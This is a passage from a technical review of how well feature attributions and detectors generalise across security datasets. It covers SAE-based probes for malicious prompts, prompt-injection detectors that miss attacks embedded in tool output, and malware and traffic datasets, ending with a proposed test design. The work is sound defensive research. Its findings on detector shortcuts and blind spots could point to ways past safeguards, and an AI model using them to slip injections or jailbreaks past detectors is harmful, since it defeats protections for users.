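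Fomin gives some evidence that retention measures something useful. Features above the cut-off separated malicious from benign prompts better, and how often they were active varied less between malicious datasets. But Fomin calculated these measures from the same 18 datasets, so they don't show whether retention would predict how useful a feature would be on a new dataset.

### Why comparing firing rates misses some shortcuts

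A simpler way to look for shortcuts is to compare how often a feature fires on malicious and benign prompts. If the two rates are similar, the feature gives little evidence about whether a prompt is malicious, so a large coefficient is suspicious. Fomin divided the rate on malicious prompts by the rate on benign ones and treated a ratio below 1.5 as weak separation. The table compares this check with retention for the top 50 features in the Llama probe.

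| | Firing ratio below 1.5 | Firing ratio 1.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Low retention (shortcut) | 8 | 6 |
| High retention (stable) | 13 | 23 |

The check finds eight of the 14 shortcuts. It misses the other six because the overall firing rates combine all the datasets. Suppose a feature fires on 10% of 4,000 benign prompts, 10% of 3,000 malicious prompts from several sources, and 80% of 1,000 malicious prompts from one more dataset. It fires on 27.5% of the malicious prompts overall, 2.75 times the benign rate, so it looks like a good sign of malice. Without the last dataset, the two rates are equal and the feature is useless. One of the six missed shortcuts kept only 3% of its coefficient when Jayavibhav was left out.

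However, the number six depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 1.0, the check misses 11 of the 14 shortcuts, and with 2.0 or 3.0 it misses one. A higher cut-off may also flag more of the stable features.

The check also works poorly for features that indicate benign prompts. A feature that fires ten times as often on benign prompts as on malicious ones has a ratio of 0.1, which counts as weak separation even though the feature separates the classes well. Three of the 14 shortcuts fired less often on malicious prompts than on benign ones, so they may be misclassified. Dividing the larger rate by the smaller one would avoid this.

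### Reweighting the explanation

To keep shortcuts from dominating the explanation of a flagged prompt, Fomin proposes multiplying each feature's attribution by its retention:

$$\text{reweighted attribution}_j=z_j\,w_j\,r_j$$

Reweighting changed which features were in the top 20 for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts. The features that dropped out had an average retention of 0.265, compared with 0.990 for those that replaced them. Fomin describes the reweighted explanations as more reliable.

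These results don't show that, because the calculation almost guarantees them. Multiplying by retention moves low-retention features down the ranking and high-retention features up, and a prompt counts as changed if even one of its top 20 features is replaced. Shuffling the retention values among the features might change nearly as many rankings, but Fomin didn't report that comparison.

The reweighted attribution is also less faithful to the probe, which uses $w_j$ rather than $w_jr_j$. Suppose a probe has a constant of −3, and two features contribute 4 and 1 to a prompt's score. The score is 2, which gives a probability of 0.88, so the probe flags the prompt. If the features have retentions of 0.1 and 1, their reweighted attributions are 0.4 and 1, so the second feature ranks first. But the probe still flags the prompt without the second feature, with a probability of 0.73, while removing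 the first reduces the probability to 0.12.

An analyst who saw only the reweighted ranking would believe the probe flagged the prompt for a sound reason. In the newsgroups example, by contrast, the explanation was useful because it exposed "Posting" as a shortcut. Showing the original attribution and the retention in separate columns would warn the analyst without hiding what the probe did. A developer who doesn't want the probe to use a feature can retrain it without that feature and explain the new probe instead.

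It is also unclear how the paper handles negative retention. The method section says retention is limited to between 0 and 2, but the appendix reports negative values for the 21 features whose coefficients changed sign. If the limits apply, those features get a reweighted attribution of zero. Otherwise their attributions change sign, so features that pushed the probe towards classifying a prompt as malicious appear to have pushed it away.

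No one has yet tested whether the new rankings help people, which Fomin leaves for future work. An example from the paper suggests that such a test would be worthwhile. The probe gives an English role-play jailbreak a 0.896 probability of being malicious. Several of its ten largest attributions go to features with fitting descriptions, such as toxic role-play, but others go to features described as non-English text or encoding, garbled characters, and multilingual text. Those descriptions may be wrong, or the probe may have learned to associate other languages with malice from Yanismiraoui, a multilingual dataset in which every prompt is malicious.

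The list also leaves out most of the evidence against malice. The ten attributions add up to about 59.7, but a probability of 0.896 corresponds to a score of only 2.15, so the remaining features and the constant must add up to about −57.5. Each of the ten contributes at least 2.27, so removing any one of them would bring the score below zero and change the prediction. The order of the features is therefore little help in identifying which of them the decision depended on.

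### Did the shortcuts cause the gap?

Removing the 14 shortcuts made almost no difference to performance on new datasets, which suggests that they weren't the main reason it was poor. In the discussion, Fomin gives the result as a fall of 0.1 points in the AUC for all the datasets combined, but in the appendix he gives it as a fall from 0.867 to 0.866 in the average AUC of the datasets that contain both classes. The AUC rose by 2.8 points on Deepset and fell by 2.4 on Jayavibhav. Fomin concludes that other features make up for the missing ones, and doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the poor performance.

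The experiment doesn't rule out shortcuts as the cause, either, because Fomin looked for them only among the 50 features with the largest coefficients, out of the SAE's 131,072. The other features may contain the same information about the source, just as the Android detector had many signs of an app's age besides the ones Liu and colleagues identified. If the appendix describes the average correctly, the result also leaves out the five benign datasets, so it wouldn't show any change in false alarms on them.

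The gap and the shortcuts also come from different classifiers. The probe that uses Llama's activations directly had the AUC of 0.912. The probe with SAE features had an AUC of only 0.838 under LODO, so the attributions explain the weaker of the two. For Gemma, the probe with SAE features was more accurate (76.2% against 68.3%).

Other attempts to close the gap did little. Removing 22 shortcuts from the Gemma probe improved LODO performance by 0.7 points. Training Llama's probe so that its internal representation didn't reveal the source dataset improved performance by 0.4 points, but the effect on individual datasets varied widely. Giving more weight to small datasets or balancing the attack categories made performance slightly worse.

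### Looking for replications

No independent team seems to have repeated the retention analysis. Other researchers have mostly adopted LODO or cited the result. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) uses LODO as one of several checks on its detector, and *GuardNet* (2026) cites the 8.4-point gap as a warning about standard benchmarks. Related experiments do support the broader finding that detectors learn the form of their training data.

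An earlier study, *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), found much larger failures in probes each trained on one malicious and one benign dataset. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources, but the Llama-3.1-8B probes detected only 15% or 42% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, depending on the malicious training dataset. Fomin's Llama probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench under LODO. Training on many datasets probably helped Fomin's probe, though the two studies' probes also differed in other ways.

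Wang and colleagues also tested what the probes had learned without using attributions. They had a language model replace the harmful content of each AdvBench request with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure. The Llama probe recognised only 20.6% of these harmless requests as benign, but 96.0% after they were paraphrased. This is strong evidence that the probe relied on phrasing, because the requests were harmless in both cases. A retention score can't provide such evidence because it doesn't show what a feature responds to.

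Detectors already in use have similar problems. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested 15 released prompt-injection detectors, with each one's threshold set to allow 1% false alarms. One of them, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, which consists of the output of software tools. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It also included 53 of the 62 attacks from InjecAgent, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside tool output, PIGuard was no better at detecting the attacks in its training data (52.1% detected) than the others (55.8%).

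The closest follow-up, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), comes from the same company. David and Fomin used LODO on 13 datasets and three language models, again including Llama-3.1-8B. They didn't repeat the comparison with cross-validation, but they tested whether malicious prompts from different datasets shift a model's activations in the same direction. For each dataset, they subtracted the average activations of benign prompts from those of malicious ones. They compared the resulting directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones.

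For Gemma-4-12B, the average cosine was 0.18, which suggests that each dataset had its own version of "malicious". When David and Fomin added a short instruction to classify the message and read the activations after it, the cosine rose to 0.90. A direction calculated without one dataset also became better at detecting that dataset's attacks, with the AUC rising from 0.74 to about 0.93. Adding an unrelated sentence had nearly the same effect on the AUC. Much of the apparent disagreement between datasets therefore came from where in the text the researchers read the activations. This position also affected the share of shortcuts among the top features in Fomin's Llama probe, which was about 30% at the end of the user's message and 46% four tokens later.

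## Why diverse and current security data are hard to obtain

Fomin could combine prompts from 18 sources because they are all text, which a language model can read. Malware and network traffic are harder to combine. A cross-dataset test of attributions needs datasets that come from different sources but record the same features, cover the same dates and have reliable labels. Few public security datasets meet all of these conditions, mainly because of copyright, privacy and slow labelling. Most remedies make the data less realistic, less current or harder to check.

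### Windows malware without the benign files

Researchers share malware freely, but copyright often prevents them from sharing benign programs. Anderson and Roth (2018), in *EMBER*, add that VirusTotal sells access to files in bulk but forbids customers to pass them on. Anderson and Roth therefore published features of 1.1 million Windows files from 2017 instead of the files themselves. They also published each file's SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint that other researchers can use to look for the same file elsewhere.

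The main later collections take a similar approach.

| Dataset | Dates | Malicious | Benign | Available to researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER-2018 | In or before 2018 | 400,000 | 400,000 | Features |
| SOREL-20M | January 2017 to April 2019 | 9.9 million | 9.5 million | Features, disarmed malware |
| BODMAS | August 2019 to September 2020 | 57,293 | 77,142 | Features, malware on request |
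| EMBER-2024 | September 2023 to December 2024 | 1.62 million | 1.62 million | Features |

EMBER-2018 also has 200,000 unlabelled files, according to *Towards an Automated Pipeline for Detecting and Classifying Malware through Machine Learning* (2021). About 89% of the files in EMBER-2024 are for Windows, and the rest are Android apps, Linux programs and PDFs. The four datasets have no files from the three years between BODMAS and EMBER-2024, and none from 2025 or 2026. Comparing BODMAS with EMBER-2024 therefore mixes a change of source with several years of change in malware and ordinary software.

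None of the four includes the benign files. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides code to download the originals, but it works only for people with access to VirusTotal's interface. The paper also mentions that seven years after the first EMBER was released, its creators still can't legally distribute its benign files.

*SOREL-20M* (Harang and Rudd, 2020) released nearly 10 million malicious files with two header fields set to zero so that the files can't run. If someone computed new features from these files and added benign programs from elsewhere, every malicious file would have zeros in those fields, and a detector could reach near-perfect accuracy by checking for them. A faithful attribution would rank the two fields first, which would reveal the mistake.

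The malware files in BODMAS are available only on request. According to the BODMAS website, academics should write from a university address, company researchers should provide a letter of justification, and recipients may not share the files beyond their co-authors. The student who handled requests has since graduated, and a labmate took over. Access to a dataset can therefore depend on whether someone from the original team still handles requests.

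Publishing features solves the copyright problem, but it limits later researchers to those features. EMBER-2018, SOREL-20M and BODMAS use version 2 of the EMBER features, which has 2,381 numbers per file. EMBER-2024 uses version 3, which has 2,568 numbers and changes several of the old feature groups. A detector trained on the published BODMAS features therefore can't run on the EMBER-2024 features. To compare the two datasets directly, a researcher would have to obtain the original files for one of them and compute the feature version used by the other.

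The features also limit what an analyst can learn from an attribution. The original EMBER code assigns the names of imported functions to 1,024 numbered bins, so many names share a bin. If SHAP gives a high score to one bin, the analyst has to look up which function in the file belongs there. EMBER's raw features include the names, but BODMAS provides only the final numbers. For a benign BODMAS file, the analyst would need to find the program elsewhere.

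Researchers without a varied supply of benign software may use what is easy to get, such as the programs that come with Windows. Anderson and Roth describe a malware classifier from Adobe that was trained on about 100,000 malicious files and 16,000 benign ones. Most of the benign files were part of Windows, and critics suggested that the classifier had learned to separate Windows programs from everything else. On EMBER's test set, it raised a very large number of false alarms and detected little of the malware.

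### Labels that change after release

Nobody can inspect a million programs by hand, so dataset creators usually label them with antivirus engines, which often disagree. The first EMBER dataset, from Anderson and Roth, counted a file as malicious only if more than 40 engines on VirusTotal flagged it, and as benign if none did. They admit that this made the dataset relatively easy to classify. LAMDA, the Android dataset from Haque and colleagues, requires only four detections. *FLAME* (2024), which studies detectors that learn from data spread over many devices, uses a threshold of two and notes that no definitive threshold exists.

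A file with three detections is therefore malware in *FLAME*, but Haque and colleagues would discard it as uncertain. Raising the threshold from four detections to ten reduces the number of malicious apps in LAMDA from 369,906 to 155,376. Two detectors could rely on different features only because their creators chose different thresholds. Discarding uncertain files also removes many hard cases, so a detector may perform better on the dataset than in use.

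Engines also change their verdicts, especially on new malware. Joyce and colleagues recorded the verdicts on each file within a day of its first appearance on VirusTotal, then checked again at least 90 days later. They labelled a file benign only if no engine flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. They labelled a file malicious only if at least five engines with no known business ties to each other detected it, since related engines may copy each other's verdicts.

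This process identified 6,315 malicious files that no engine had detected at first. A dataset labelled on the first day would have listed them all as benign. Joyce and colleagues kept these files as a separate challenge set, and their detectors also did worse on them. For 32-bit Windows programs, a random malicious file scored below a random benign one about 0.2% of the time on the ordinary test set and 3.1% of the time on the challenge set. The comparison is slightly flawed because the challenge files come from all 64 weeks of collection, while the benign files come only from the last 12.

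Haque and colleagues compared old and current verdicts on the malware in LAMDA. They found that 91% of the samples from 2013 now had more detections than in the older records. Among the samples from 2017, 48% had fewer detections and another 5% now counted as benign. The verdicts on about two thirds of the samples from 2022 had not changed, but the engines may not have scanned those samples again, so their labels could still change. The comparison covers only apps first labelled malicious, so it doesn't show how many apps first labelled benign later turned out to be malware.

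That second kind of error matters more for attributions. If engines miss a new malware family, its samples enter the training data labelled as benign, and the detector learns to treat the family's features as signs that software is benign. An attribution can then accurately reflect what the detector learned, and an analyst may mistake it for a finding about benign software.

To test the effect of uncertain labels, Haque and colleagues built ten versions of LAMDA. Each kept all the benign apps but only the malware with a particular number of detections, from 4 to 13. A LightGBM detector's F1 on data from the training years ranged from 0.69 to 0.86, with no clear trend as the number of detections increased. They conclude that label noise is probably not the main reason detectors get worse over time. However, the training and test labels came from the same rule, so a mistake the engines make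 consistently would not lower the F1.

Waiting for verdicts to settle makes labels more reliable but the data less current. With the 90-day wait used in EMBER-2024, a dataset would be at least three months old when published. Researchers also need repeated access to VirusTotal, which a small group may not be able to afford.

### Old malware and new benign apps

A malicious app can enter a dataset only after someone has discovered it and enough antivirus engines have flagged it. This delay helps explain why researchers so often pair old malware with new benign apps, a mismatch that reversed some of Drebin's attributions.

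AndroZoo makes malicious and benign apps available in one place, and by June 2026 it held 27,429,858 apps from Google Play and other sources. Its *Access Conditions* require users to apply from an institutional email address and limit each user to 500,000 apps over six months, less than 2% of the archive. In its *API Documentation*, AndroZoo also asks users to keep to about 20 downloads at a time, or 40 outside Europe.

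Haque and colleagues ran into these limits when they built LAMDA, and AndroZoo temporarily blocked their requests. Their university's security software flagged the incoming malware as a possible attack, so they needed approval from the university's cybersecurity team. Many apps also failed to decompile, often because of obfuscation or damaged files. Leaving these apps out may make the remaining malware easier to detect than malware in general.

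They aimed for 50,000 malicious and 50,000 benign apps from each year between 2013 and 2025, except 2015, for which AndroZoo had no usable entries. Recent malware was much scarcer than recent benign apps.

| Year | Malicious | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 44,383 | 42,048 |
| 2022 | 41,648 | 44,768 |
| 2023 | 7,892 | 46,462 |
| 2024 | 794 | 47,633 |
| 2025 | 23 | 44,640 |

In the years up to 2022, 42% of LAMDA's apps are malicious, but in 2024 and 2025 fewer than 1% are. Haque and colleagues tried to balance malicious and benign apps in each year, and they attribute the shortage of recent malware to their threshold of four detections and to a lack of up-to-date samples in AndroZoo. Because of this imbalance, a detector trained on a random sample of the whole dataset could learn that features of recent apps indicate benign software.

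The shortage of malware also distorts measurements of drift. Haque and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on apps from later years. From 2018 to 2025, LightGBM detected 36% of the malware on average and wrongly flagged 1.3% of the benign apps. If these rates were the same every year, F1 would be 0.52 on the 2022 mix of malware and benign apps, 0.34 on the 2024 mix and 0.03 on the 2025 mix. Much of the sharp fall in F1 they report between 2023 and 2024 could therefore come from the shortage of malware rather than from a change in how malware works.

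Matching the classes within each period avoids both problems. Joyce and colleagues took equal numbers of malicious and benign files of each format every week. In LAMDA, matching would discard nearly all the recent benign apps, leaving 794 pairs from 2024 and 23 from 2025. Equal numbers are also unrealistic, since benign files are far more common in practice.

Collecting samples continuously would keep the data current. Joyce and colleagues published their collection code for this purpose, but it only works with access to VirusTotal. Haque and colleagues let others add newer apps to LAMDA, but only for testing, because adding them to the training data would change the list of features. If Android introduces a new permission in 2027, for example, LAMDA will have no column for it, so attributions won't be able to include it.

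Even malicious and benign apps from the same years can differ in ways unrelated to malicious behaviour. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2022), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls. The most widespread was sampling bias, where the data don't represent the real-world mix. It was at least partly present in 90% of the papers. Their example is AndroZoo, where most benign apps come from Google Play but much of the malware comes from Chinese app stores. The address play.google.com was among the features Drebin relied on most to recognise benign apps, so the detector had partly learned which store an app came from.

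### Real traffic is private and test networks have faults

Traffic from a real network can reveal which sites people visit and what they send, so organisations that publish captures usually remove the contents and disguise the addresses. This protects users but also removes much of the evidence researchers would need to check a label. Real traffic is hard to label even without these changes, because an attack that nobody noticed will look like ordinary activity.

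Test networks avoid both problems. CICIDS2017 contains the simulated activity of 25 users over five days in July 2017, along with attacks launched at set times from known machines, so each flow could be labelled by its time and addresses. But the setup can create its own shortcuts, as with the TTL values in UNSW-NB15, and the software that turns packets into flows can add more.

*Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) reports several such faults. The software closed some flows too early, so the last few packets of a connection became a separate, very short flow. Some flows were labelled as attacks although the attacking machine had sent nothing harmful in them. Correcting the software and the labels meant rebuilding or relabelling more than 20% of the traffic.

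Such a fault can affect attributions without hurting accuracy. If attacks leave more of these short fragments than benign traffic does, flow duration or packet count will help predict the label, and SHAP may rank it highly. *Error Prevalence in NIDS Datasets*, a 2022 follow-up that Engelen also worked on, reports errors in the 2018 successor as well. The same software produced both datasets, so a detector could transfer from one to the other partly by learning a fault they share. Researchers can use corrected versions, but results on those aren't comparable with the many published results on the originals.

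Data holders could also run the tests themselves. A researcher would send a detector to a network operator, who would run it on real traffic and return only the scores. This keeps the traffic private, but outsiders can't check the labels or look for faults like those in CICIDS2017. Harang and Rudd complain that most malware detectors are already evaluated on private data, which makes progress hard to measure.

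For attributions, the operator would also have to compute the SHAP values, and publishing them could reveal some of the traffic. With a linear detector, anyone who knows a feature's weight and average can work out its original value from its SHAP value. SHAP values averaged over many flows reveal much less, but they can only be used to compare global attributions.

### Prompts from games and templates

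Real attacks on language models are mixed in with private conversations and company documents, so the companies that run these systems have much better data than they can publish. Public datasets rely heavily on competitions and examples written by researchers. Mosscap, for instance, comes from a game in which players tried to make a chatbot reveal a password, and LLMail comes from a contest to hijack an email assistant. Participants had clear goals, could retry easily and faced no consequences, so their prompts may differ from those of real attackers.

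Benign prompts usually come from a different source than the attacks. Enron's employees, for example, wrote their emails around 2000, two decades before anyone tried to inject instructions into a language model. Combining these emails with LLMail's attacks creates a date mismatch like the one in the Android data, except that here the benign examples are older. A detector could separate the two classes by old-fashioned business vocabulary or by any mention of a chatbot. The success of the dataset classifier on Fomin's benchmark suggests that the benchmark had many such differences.

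Templates make some datasets smaller than they look. InjecAgent has 1,054 test cases, but they all come from combining 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions. If a researcher splits the cases at random, nearly every instruction in the test set will also appear in the training set. Splitting by instruction prevents this, but leaves only 62 independent attack examples.

Researchers can use a language model to write as many new attacks as they want, along with harmless prompts in the same style, so that topic, length and format are balanced between the classes. But generated text can contain patterns typical of the model that wrote it, and if one model writes the attacks but not the harmless prompts, those patterns become another shortcut for the classifier. Generated attacks also can't show what real attackers will try next. Examples of both classes from one real application would be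 better evidence, but someone would have to label private messages.

### Separate names, shared origins

Datasets with different names can contain some of the same files. EMBER-2018 and SOREL-20M both cover 2017 and 2018. LAMDA, *FLAME* and the experiments by Liu and colleagues all use apps from AndroZoo. Published hashes make exact duplicates easy to find but miss near-duplicates, because changing a single byte of a program changes its SHA-256 hash.

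Joyce and colleagues also removed near-duplicates, using TLSH, which gives similar files similar fingerprints, and keeping only one file from each close pair. But they compared files only within the same week, so slightly altered copies of a program could appear in several weeks and in both the training and test sets. In addition, 12 malware families account for 34% of the malicious files. High accuracy on the test set may therefore depend heavily on variants of programs in the training set.

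Overlap in malware families between datasets is realistic for a company that wants to know how well its detector will work next month, because attackers reuse their programs. But it's a problem when testing whether attributions generalise, since a feature may stay important in two datasets only because both contain the same large family. Removing shared families would give a stricter test, but it depends on family names that antivirus engines also supply.

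Shared labels are harder to detect than shared files. If VirusTotal's engines consistently label some kind of harmless program as malicious, two datasets that use those labels will contain the same mistake even if they have no files in common. A detector that learns the mistake from one dataset will score higher on the other, and its attributions will look stable too. Labels from another source would reveal the mistake, but experts would have to inspect at least a sample by hand.

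Splitting a dataset by date reduces some of the overlap. Harang and Rudd recommend training on SOREL-20M's files up to November 2018 and testing on those from January 2019 onwards. This takes no extra work if the dates are available, but earlier collections lacked recent files with timestamps, which is partly why Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues created *BODMAS*. Even when a file has a date, it is usually the date somebody first submitted or observed the file, which can be long after its author wrote it.

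The mix of classes can also differ between the training and test sets. In SOREL-20M, 60% of the training files are malicious, compared with 32% of the test files. SHAP attributions for the same detector and file would therefore depend on which set was used as the reference data.

### Adding obfuscated malware to the training data

More varied training data don't always make a detector generalise better, as Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, found with six Windows datasets. They chose datasets with version 2 of the EMBER features, so that one detector could run on all of them. Besides EMBER-2018, SOREL-20M and BODMAS, they used three smaller ones:

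- ERMDS has about 107,000 files from 2022 and focuses on obfuscation, which disguises a program's code or packs it.
- TRITIUM has about 37,000 files from threats that occurred naturally in 2022.
- INFERNO has 2,864 files, half of them malware built with tools that security testers use to imitate attackers.

They trained one group of detectors on EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, and a second group on the same data plus ERMDS. Each group covered all 24 combinations of four kinds of tree ensemble, two ways of reducing the number of features, and three target feature counts. For each combination, they trained two models on separate halves of the data and took a weighted average of their outputs. The table shows the results for LightGBM with 384 selected features, which performed best in both groups on held-out data from the training sources.

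| Test data | F1 without ERMDS | F1 with ERMDS | AUC without ERMDS | AUC with ERMDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as training | 98.27 | 98.12 | 99.84 | 99.82 |
| TRITIUM | 98.22 | 98.07 | 99.79 | 99.76 |
| INFERNO | 92.30 | 93.04 | 97.72 | 98.40 |
| SOREL-20M | 83.50 | 56.73 | 94.92 | 65.42 |

Adding ERMDS made little difference in the first three rows, but on SOREL-20M it cut the share of malware that the detector caught at a 1% false-alarm rate from 35.5% to 6.0%. ERMDS made up only about a tenth of the labelled data, and the ordinary held-out test showed almost no sign of this drop.

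The drop was smaller between the best detectors in each group, from an F1 of 85.54 on SOREL-20M to 69.68. Vieira and colleagues picked these two detectors by their results on SOREL-20M itself, so both scores are probably a little too high. Comparing the same combination in both groups avoids that problem.

They explain the poor results on SOREL-20M partly by changes over time, but the dates don't fit the simple explanation that detectors get worse as they age. They tested only on SOREL's final period, January to April 2019, which falls between the dates of EMBER-2018 and those of BODMAS. TRITIUM is at least a year newer than any training data in the first group, yet the F1 score on it was 98.22. Differences in how the creators collected and labelled the files may matter more here than the files' age.

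The first group's result on ERMDS shows how misleading F1 can be. LightGBM scored an F1 of 83.73 but an AUC of only 55.03, barely better than chance. Vieira and colleagues list 30,229 malicious and 76,662 benign files in ERMDS, but such a high F1 would be impossible with that mix and that AUC. If they swapped the two counts by mistake, a detector that flagged every file would have an F1 of 83.5. LightGBM had therefore probably learned almost nothing that applied to ERMDS.

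Small datasets also make some comparisons unreliable. Vieira and colleagues report the share of malware each detector caught while wrongly flagging only 0.1% of benign files. INFERNO has 1,432 benign files, so 0.1% is one or two files, and one unusual program can greatly change the result. With LightGBM, the share caught in INFERNO fell from 81.91% to 45.15% after the researchers added ERMDS, although F1 and AUC both rose. Harang and Rudd found that 3 to 4 million files were enough to rank detectors consistently and measure their performance at low false-alarm rates.

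Vieira and colleagues think ERMDS hurt performance because its features have a different distribution from those of the other datasets. One possible mechanism is that signs of packing indicate malware in SOREL-20M but not in ERMDS, so training on ERMDS taught the detector to ignore them. The researchers computed no attributions, so their results can't confirm this. They also repeated the scaling and feature selection after adding ERMDS, so the second group of detectors may have been trained on different features as well as different files.

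## How to design a cross-dataset test of attributions

A cross-dataset test of attributions might have shown why adding ERMDS hurt the malware detectors that Vieira and colleagues trained. No published standard covers such tests, so the procedure below is based on what worked and what went wrong in the studies described so far. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Choose one question.** The table below shows what to change and what to keep fixed for each of the four questions in the first section.
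2. **Align the features and labels.** Compute the same features with the same software, apply one labelling rule, and match the dates and the mix of classes.
3. **Check for duplicates.** Look for near-duplicates as well as exact copies, and for datasets that drew on the same archive.
4. **Fix the attribution method, its settings and the reference data.** Also choose the measure of agreement and the value of $k$ before looking at the results.
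5. **Measure repeat-run agreement within each dataset.**
6. **Compare across datasets.** Judge the result against both chance and the repeat runs.

| Question | Change | Keep fixed | Compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the best method stay best? | The dataset, with a new classifier for each | Methods, metric, classifier design | Each method's rank |
| 2. Does an explanation stay faithful? | The explained inputs | Classifier, reference data | Faithfulness relative to a random ranking |
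| 3. Do classifiers rely on the same features? | The training dataset | Classifier design, explained inputs, reference data | Feature rankings |
| 4. Do the reference data matter? | The reference data | Classifier, explained inputs | Attributions for each input |

For question 3, each explained input will come from a dataset that at least one of the classifiers was not trained on. Using equal numbers of inputs from both datasets treats the classifiers alike, and reporting the results separately for each half shows whether they depend on which dataset the inputs come from.

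### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose two linear spam filters are trained on datasets A and B. Filter A gives each link a weight of 0.8, and filter B gives it 0.4. In A, spam emails have three links on average, and all emails together have one. In B, these averages are five and four. For each filter, the average SHAP value of links for spam is the weight times the difference between these two averages.

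| Filter | Explained spam | Reference data | Calculation | Average SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | 0.8 × (3 − 1) | 1.6 |
| B | A | A | 0.4 × (3 − 1) | 0.8 |
| A | B | A | 0.8 × (5 − 1) | 3.2 |
| A | A | B | 0.8 × (3 − 4) | −0.8 |
| B | B | B | 0.4 × (5 − 4) | 0.4 |

Filter B's weight on links is half as large as filter A's, but a researcher who compared only the first and last rows might conclude that filter B relies on links a quarter as much. The middle rows show that the new reference data had the largest effect and reversed the sign.

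Changing one thing at a time gives −0.8, +1.6 and −2.4, which sum to −1.6, but changing everything at once gives −1.2. The totals differ because the effect of each change depends on the others. Running all eight combinations of filter, inputs and reference data would show how large these interactions are, and requires training only two classifiers.

Using each dataset as its own reference can also hide a change. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes a model that adds two features. In the training data, the first feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. In the new data, the two ranges swap, but the distribution of outputs stays the same. If the training data remain the reference, the first feature's average SHAP value rises from 0 to 1 and the second's falls from 0 to −1. If the new data become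 the reference, both averages stay at 0 and the SHAP values have the same distribution as before.

Comparing each feature's histogram across the two datasets doesn't rule out such changes. *Explanation Shift* (2023) shows that conditional SHAP values can change when only the correlation between features changes, as with the packed files.

### The type of classifier as a further control

The classifiers also need the same design, because two classifiers can agree on a prediction and still have quite different attributions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on each of 24 tabular datasets, then compared SHAP values for inputs on which all five models made the same prediction. The average Spearman correlation was 0.676 between two tree ensembles but 0.415 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression.

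The type of model may not account for the whole gap, because the explanation software changed with it. Thackshanaramana used TreeSHAP for the trees and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression. With LIME, which can explain both, the gap on five of the datasets was only 0.078 (0.658 against 0.580). But LIME may hide some of the difference between the models, because it fits a linear approximation to each one.

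Another experiment compared the attributions of models trained on the same split of the data. Those of two XGBoost models with different random seeds correlated at 1.000, and those of XGBoost and logistic regression at 0.369. Thackshanaramana concludes that variation between training runs explains none of the gap. However, XGBoost's default settings use every row and feature for each tree, so changing the seed probably produced the same model twice. Neural networks, which do change with the seed, had an average correlation of 0.552 with each other, barely above the 0.509 between a neural network and a tree ensemble.

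A second type of classifier provides a useful baseline. Suppose a Random Forest's top ten features overlap by 0.30 between two datasets. If the top ten features of a Random Forest and a logistic regression trained on the same dataset also overlap by 0.30, then changing the dataset affects the top features no more than changing the type of classifier does.

### What counts as a repeat run

Repeat runs should vary everything that could differ by chance between datasets: the random seed, the training sample, the explained inputs and the reference data. One way is to split each dataset in half, train and explain a classifier on each half, and measure how much the two feature rankings overlap. The comparison between datasets should then use training sets the same size as these halves, since smaller samples usually give noisier rankings.

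Ordinary cross-validation is too easy a test because its training sets overlap. The result also depends on which features the researcher ranks. Bouke and colleagues compared SHAP rankings across folds. The rankings agreed closely over all the features, but the correlations were 0.57 to 0.66 among just the 7 to 12 entropy features they had added. A researcher who compares a subset of features between datasets should therefore measure agreement between repeat runs on the same subset.

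Correlated features are a common cause of low agreement between repeat runs. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable SHAP rankings in 52 of them. Rankings were unstable in 35% of datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% of those with 20 to 99, a range that includes most sets of traffic features. The survey used datasets curated for benchmarking, so the shares may differ elsewhere.

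Grouping correlated features before ranking them can make the rankings more consistent. *TangledFeatures* (2025), which selects features from highly correlated data, obtained nearly identical sets of top SHAP features across resamples, while two other selection methods gave much less consistent results. A cross-dataset test should use the same groups for both datasets so that the grouping doesn't add another difference between them.

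### Adjusting agreement for chance and noise

Suppose a detector has 80 features and a researcher compares top-ten lists. Two random lists overlap by 10/80, or 0.125, on average. Repeat runs overlap by 0.85 in dataset A and 0.75 in dataset B, which averages 0.80. The overlap between the datasets is 0.30. If $o$ is an overlap and $n$ the number of features, the chance-adjusted agreement is

$$\frac{o_{\text{datasets}}-k/n}{o_{\text{repeat}}-k/n}=\frac{0.30-0.125}{0.80-0.125}\approx 0.26$$

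A value of 0 means the datasets agree no better than chance, and 1 means they agree as well as repeat runs do. Here the value is about 0.25.

Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed a widely used index that also corrects for chance but uses identical lists as its maximum. If two lists share $r$ features, it is

$$\frac{rn-k^2}{k(n-k)}$$

This gives 0.20 for three shared features and 0.77 for eight, the average across the repeat runs. Dividing 0.20 by 0.77 gives 0.26 again, so the chance-adjusted agreement is one Kuncheva index divided by another.

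The correction for chance matters. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compared several stability measures on every possible pair of subsets of seven features. The only adjusted measure without a correction for chance gave very different results from all the others.

The chance-adjusted agreement reaches 1 whenever the datasets agree as well as the repeat runs, even if both overlaps are low. It therefore lacks a property that Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018) want from a stability measure in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*. According to *A novel evaluation methodology for supervised Feature Ranking algorithms* (2022), they want the measure to reach its maximum only when all the feature sets are identical.

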